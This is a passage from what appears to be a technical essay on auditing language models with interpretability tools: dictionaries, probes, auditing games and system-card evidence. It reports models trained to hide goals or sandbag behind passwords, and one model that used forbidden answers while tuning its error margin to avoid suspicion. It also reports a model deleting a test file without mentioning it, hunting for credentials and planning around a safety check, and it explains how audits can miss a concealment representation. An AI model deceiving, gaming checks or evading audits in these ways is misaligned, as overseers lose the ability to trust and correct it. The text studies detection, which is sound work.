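| The model represents X | A way to read X from the activations on new inputs, and evidence that the model uses it | Only slightly, since any tool that finds X will do |
| This is how the model does X | Correct predictions for interventions on every step, and a search for rival explanations | Yes |
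| The model has no mechanism for X | A decomposition that leaves nothing out, and a search through combinations of its parts | Yes, heavily |
| This version has the same mechanism as the last | The same interventions having the same effects in both versions | Partly, since the parts must correspond |

Suppose an auditor uses a dictionary to find a direction in a model's activations, and subtracting that direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests. A second auditor whose dictionary has no latent in that direction can still subtract it from the same model and will see the same effect, because the effect doesn't depend on the dictionary used to find the direction.

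Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show how claims can go beyond the evidence. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't establish that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer may encode something else that influences both the activations and the refusal. An intervention can test this. An auditor investigating a single incident can also rerun the prompt with a changed activation to see whether the model would have refused, but the result applies only to that prompt.

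An auditor needs more than successful interventions to claim how a model does something, since two different algorithms passed every swap test in the XOR network. An auditor who hasn't searched for other explanations can report that one fits, but not that it is the only one that does.

When an audit compares two versions of a model, finding the same latent in both is unsurprising, because a new version often inherits mechanisms from the model it started from. The latent may still have different effects in the new version. Random seeds alone would make separate dictionaries for the two versions differ. Using one dictionary for both removes that difference, but only repeating the interventions shows whether the latent's effects have changed.

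### Two dictionaries and a cover-up

The riskiest claims an audit can make from a decomposition are claims that something is absent. Suppose a model represents ten kinds of action, such as deleting a file or editing a log, by ten perpendicular unit vectors, s₁ to s₁₀, and concealment by another unit vector, c, perpendicular to all of them. Its activation is sᵢ when it performs action i openly, and sᵢ + c when it does so secretly.

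| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | Ten actions, plus "concealment" | Ten open actions and ten secret ones |
| On when the model openly deletes a file | "Deleting files" | "Deleting files openly" |
| On when the model secretly deletes a file | "Deleting files" and "concealment" | "Deleting files secretly" |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, and a sparsity penalty favours B, as it favoured the rival dictionary in the dog example.

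The labels in the table are accurate, but an auditor has to guess labels from examples. Both of B's latents for deleting files respond to text about deleting files, so the auditor may well give them the same label and find nothing when searching the labels for concealment. Ablation may not help. If the ten kinds of secret action are equally common, removing any one of B's latents affects at most 10% of cover-ups. An auditor who follows up only latents that affect at least 20% of them will report nothing, while an auditor with A will report a latent that is active in every cover-up.

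B still contains the information, because the activations of its ten "secretly" latents add up to the strength of c. Anyone with labelled examples of open and secret actions could train a linear probe on the model's activations and find c without using either dictionary. The auditor with B can truthfully report that no single latent in this dictionary passed the cut-off, but not that the model has no representation of concealment. Searching combinations of latents would be more thorough, but even 20 latents have more than a million combinations.

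Real dictionaries also fail to reconstruct part of the activations, and concealment could be in that part or in a layer that nobody decomposed. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

### The hidden-objective audit

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden goal that a model was known to have. They taught the model about errors in reward models, the automated judges that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of these errors and not to admit it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

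The three successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and it failed. The comparison suggests that deeper access helps, but it doesn't separate the value of interpretability from that of reading the training data.

Human teams can play such a game only once, so Anthropic researchers repeated it with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were both key to winning. In one run, an agent used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by further investigation. The tool only had to supply a lead,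 since the model's habit of recommending bottled water would have been equally good evidence for the hypothesis if the agent had guessed it. The researchers also developed their agents on this game, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

These rates help to show what a clean audit is worth. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden goal, and an audit finds such a goal with probability s and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the model has a hidden goal is

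0.1(1 − s) / (0.1(1 − s) + 0.9)

If an audit would find 13% of hidden goals (s = 13%) and it finds none, the chance that the model has one falls only from 10% to 8.8%. With s at 42%, it falls to 6.1%. The audit would have to find about 91% of hidden goals to lower the chance to 1%. The calculation also assumes that accidental goals are as easy to find as planted ones.

Detection rates depend on what the audited model does to avoid detection. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's pre-release methods on three models trained to commit sabotage and two benign ones. A person working with an automated agent classified all five correctly. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the result is weak evidence about whether an audit would catch a model that conceals its aims.

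### Whether prompting or a simple probe would do

If the decisive evidence is usually behaviour, an auditor might do better to spend the time on behavioural tests instead of a decomposition. *AuditBench* provides good evidence for this view. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target.

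A sparse autoencoder did help in one case, where its latents pointed to regulation and criticism of government. The investigator recognised the model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and 1 of 16 with chat alone, but in 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools. In another case, the autoencoder showed latents for the formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator failed to work out that the model was writing fake solutions to pass particular tests. Since those latents were a relevant lead, a more capable investigator might get more from the same autoencoder.

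A linear probe is another alternative that takes little compute. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between looking for parts that match a chosen concept, as a probe does, and dividing up the network before asking what each part is for. Probes avoid the problem with dictionary B, but only for concepts the auditor has thought of and has examples of. The examples also have to separate the concept from others that often occur with it. If every example of concealment also involves wrongdoing, a probe may learn to detect wrongdoing instead and then miss a model that hides something harmless.

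The usual argument for looking inside a model is that it can behave well during tests and differently elsewhere. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined a version of this problem in which models hide their abilities. One team trained three benign models and two that underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart and classified only one of the five correctly. Prompting and reading transcripts failed because the first team had trained the underperforming models to imitate a weaker model. Probes for deception flagged one of the underperforming models, but they also flagged benign models with harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

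Training each model on a single correct answer worked best, and it restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved benign models too, and the second team still classified only two of the five correctly.

The experiment shows that behavioural tests can fail, but not that a decomposition would have succeeded. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers, and found no strong evidence that the autoencoders would have changed the result. On present evidence, a dictionary is most useful to an auditor for suggesting hypotheses that nobody would otherwise have thought to test.

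### Interpretability in system cards and risk reports

Anthropic already uses dictionaries in this way, and did so to monitor Claude Mythos Preview during training, according to the model's 2026 system card. Researchers chose latents for concepts such as deception, and flagged transcripts on which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude filtered the results before people read the most worrying ones. One latent, labelled "strategic manipulation", fired while the model searched a file system for the criteria for grading its work. The reviewers could read what the model had done, so they did not have to rely on the label.

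In another episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer anyway. The model submitted the answer and widened the stated margin of error, writing that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Latents for avoiding suspicion fired as it did so, which fits its written reasoning. Anthropic also notes that no worrying latents were active when the model wrote the search, and takes their absence to suggest that the search was an accident.

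Another case in the same system card gives a reason to distrust conclusions drawn from missing latents. The model had instructions not to modify test files, but it deleted one and did not mention this in its report. An activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words, produced descriptions of worry about grading for about a tenth of the tokens, though the model never wrote about grading. Anthropic found no latent for awareness of a grader and suspected that its dictionaries were too small to have learned one. This resembles the case of dictionary B. The verbalizer could also be wrong, since Anthropic warns that it can invent details, and the prompt had mentioned rewards. But if the missing latent is weak evidence that the model was unaware of a grader, then a missing latent is also weak evidence that the database search was innocent.

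Some of the system card's best evidence comes from interventions, but a claim about a latent's effect should state the direction and strength of the intervention. In one session, an early version of the model searched for login credentials it did not have. Turning down a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Turning the latent up moderately also reduced the searching, because the model refused more often. It would therefore be misleading to say simply that the latent promotes the behaviour. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual latents often changed during the later stages of training, which is direct evidence that a latent can persist from one version of the model to the next without keeping its role.

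Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, summarises its interpretability evidence by saying that the model is aware that some reckless actions are transgressive while it engages in them. "Aware" can mean several things. In an episode from the earlier card, latents for secrecy and policy violations fired as Mythos Preview planned a way round a safety check, but the verbalizer described the plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the model getting round the check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong. An auditor should make the same distinction and, without evidence for something stronger, say only that the activations carry the information that an action breaks a rule.

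Risk reports depend even more on claims of absence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. It gives four separate arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the actual training process, and the alignment assessment. Using several is sensible, since no assessment could rule out unknown misalignment by itself.

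METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's earlier review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 had also drawn on METR's own measurements and other unpublished evidence (METR, 2026).

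Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. If that access includes the weights, the team could train a second dictionary with a different seed and check which findings remain, a test nobody can run from a written report.

### What to report

The biologists' dispute suggests what an auditor should report. Numerical taxonomy was repeatable only if the taxonomist stated the similarity coefficient and the clustering rule. An auditor should likewise state the method's simplicity criterion, the dictionary size, the sparsity level, the layers and the text used. If the auditor claims that something is absent, the report should also give the share of variance left unexplained and the cut-off below which the auditor ignored latents. A reader who saw the 20% cut-off for dictionary B would know that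 the audit could have missed many small effects.

The auditor should also report which parts are still found when the seed, size and method change. It is better to say how often each part appears, such as "in nine of ten runs", than to list only the parts found every time, because the connections common to every circuit may not work together. At least one of the methods should use a different simplicity criterion, because ten sparse dictionaries may all split concealment in the same way. If the latents change between runs but the region they span does not, the auditor should make the claim about the region.

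Every finding needs a chance baseline. This could be the same analysis of a randomised network for a description of latents, or a change of the same size in an irrelevant direction for an intervention. Anthropic used the latter when it suppressed directions in Mythos Preview linked to the model's recognition that it was being tested. Its controls were directions from pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Suppressing the test-related directions modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse, while suppressing the control directions had smaller or non-significant effects.

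Finally, the auditor should record a prediction about a new intervention before running it. For the model with ten kinds of action, the auditor might predict that subtracting c will at least halve the rate of cover-ups in new scenarios, and that subtracting random directions will not. The scenarios should include an eleventh kind of action that was absent from both dictionaries' training data. If the model represents a secret instance of this action as s₁₁ + c, A's "concealment" latent will fire, while all of B's latents may stay off. If the "concealment" latent does not fire, its label was too broad, and the auditor should limit the claim to the ten actions already tested.
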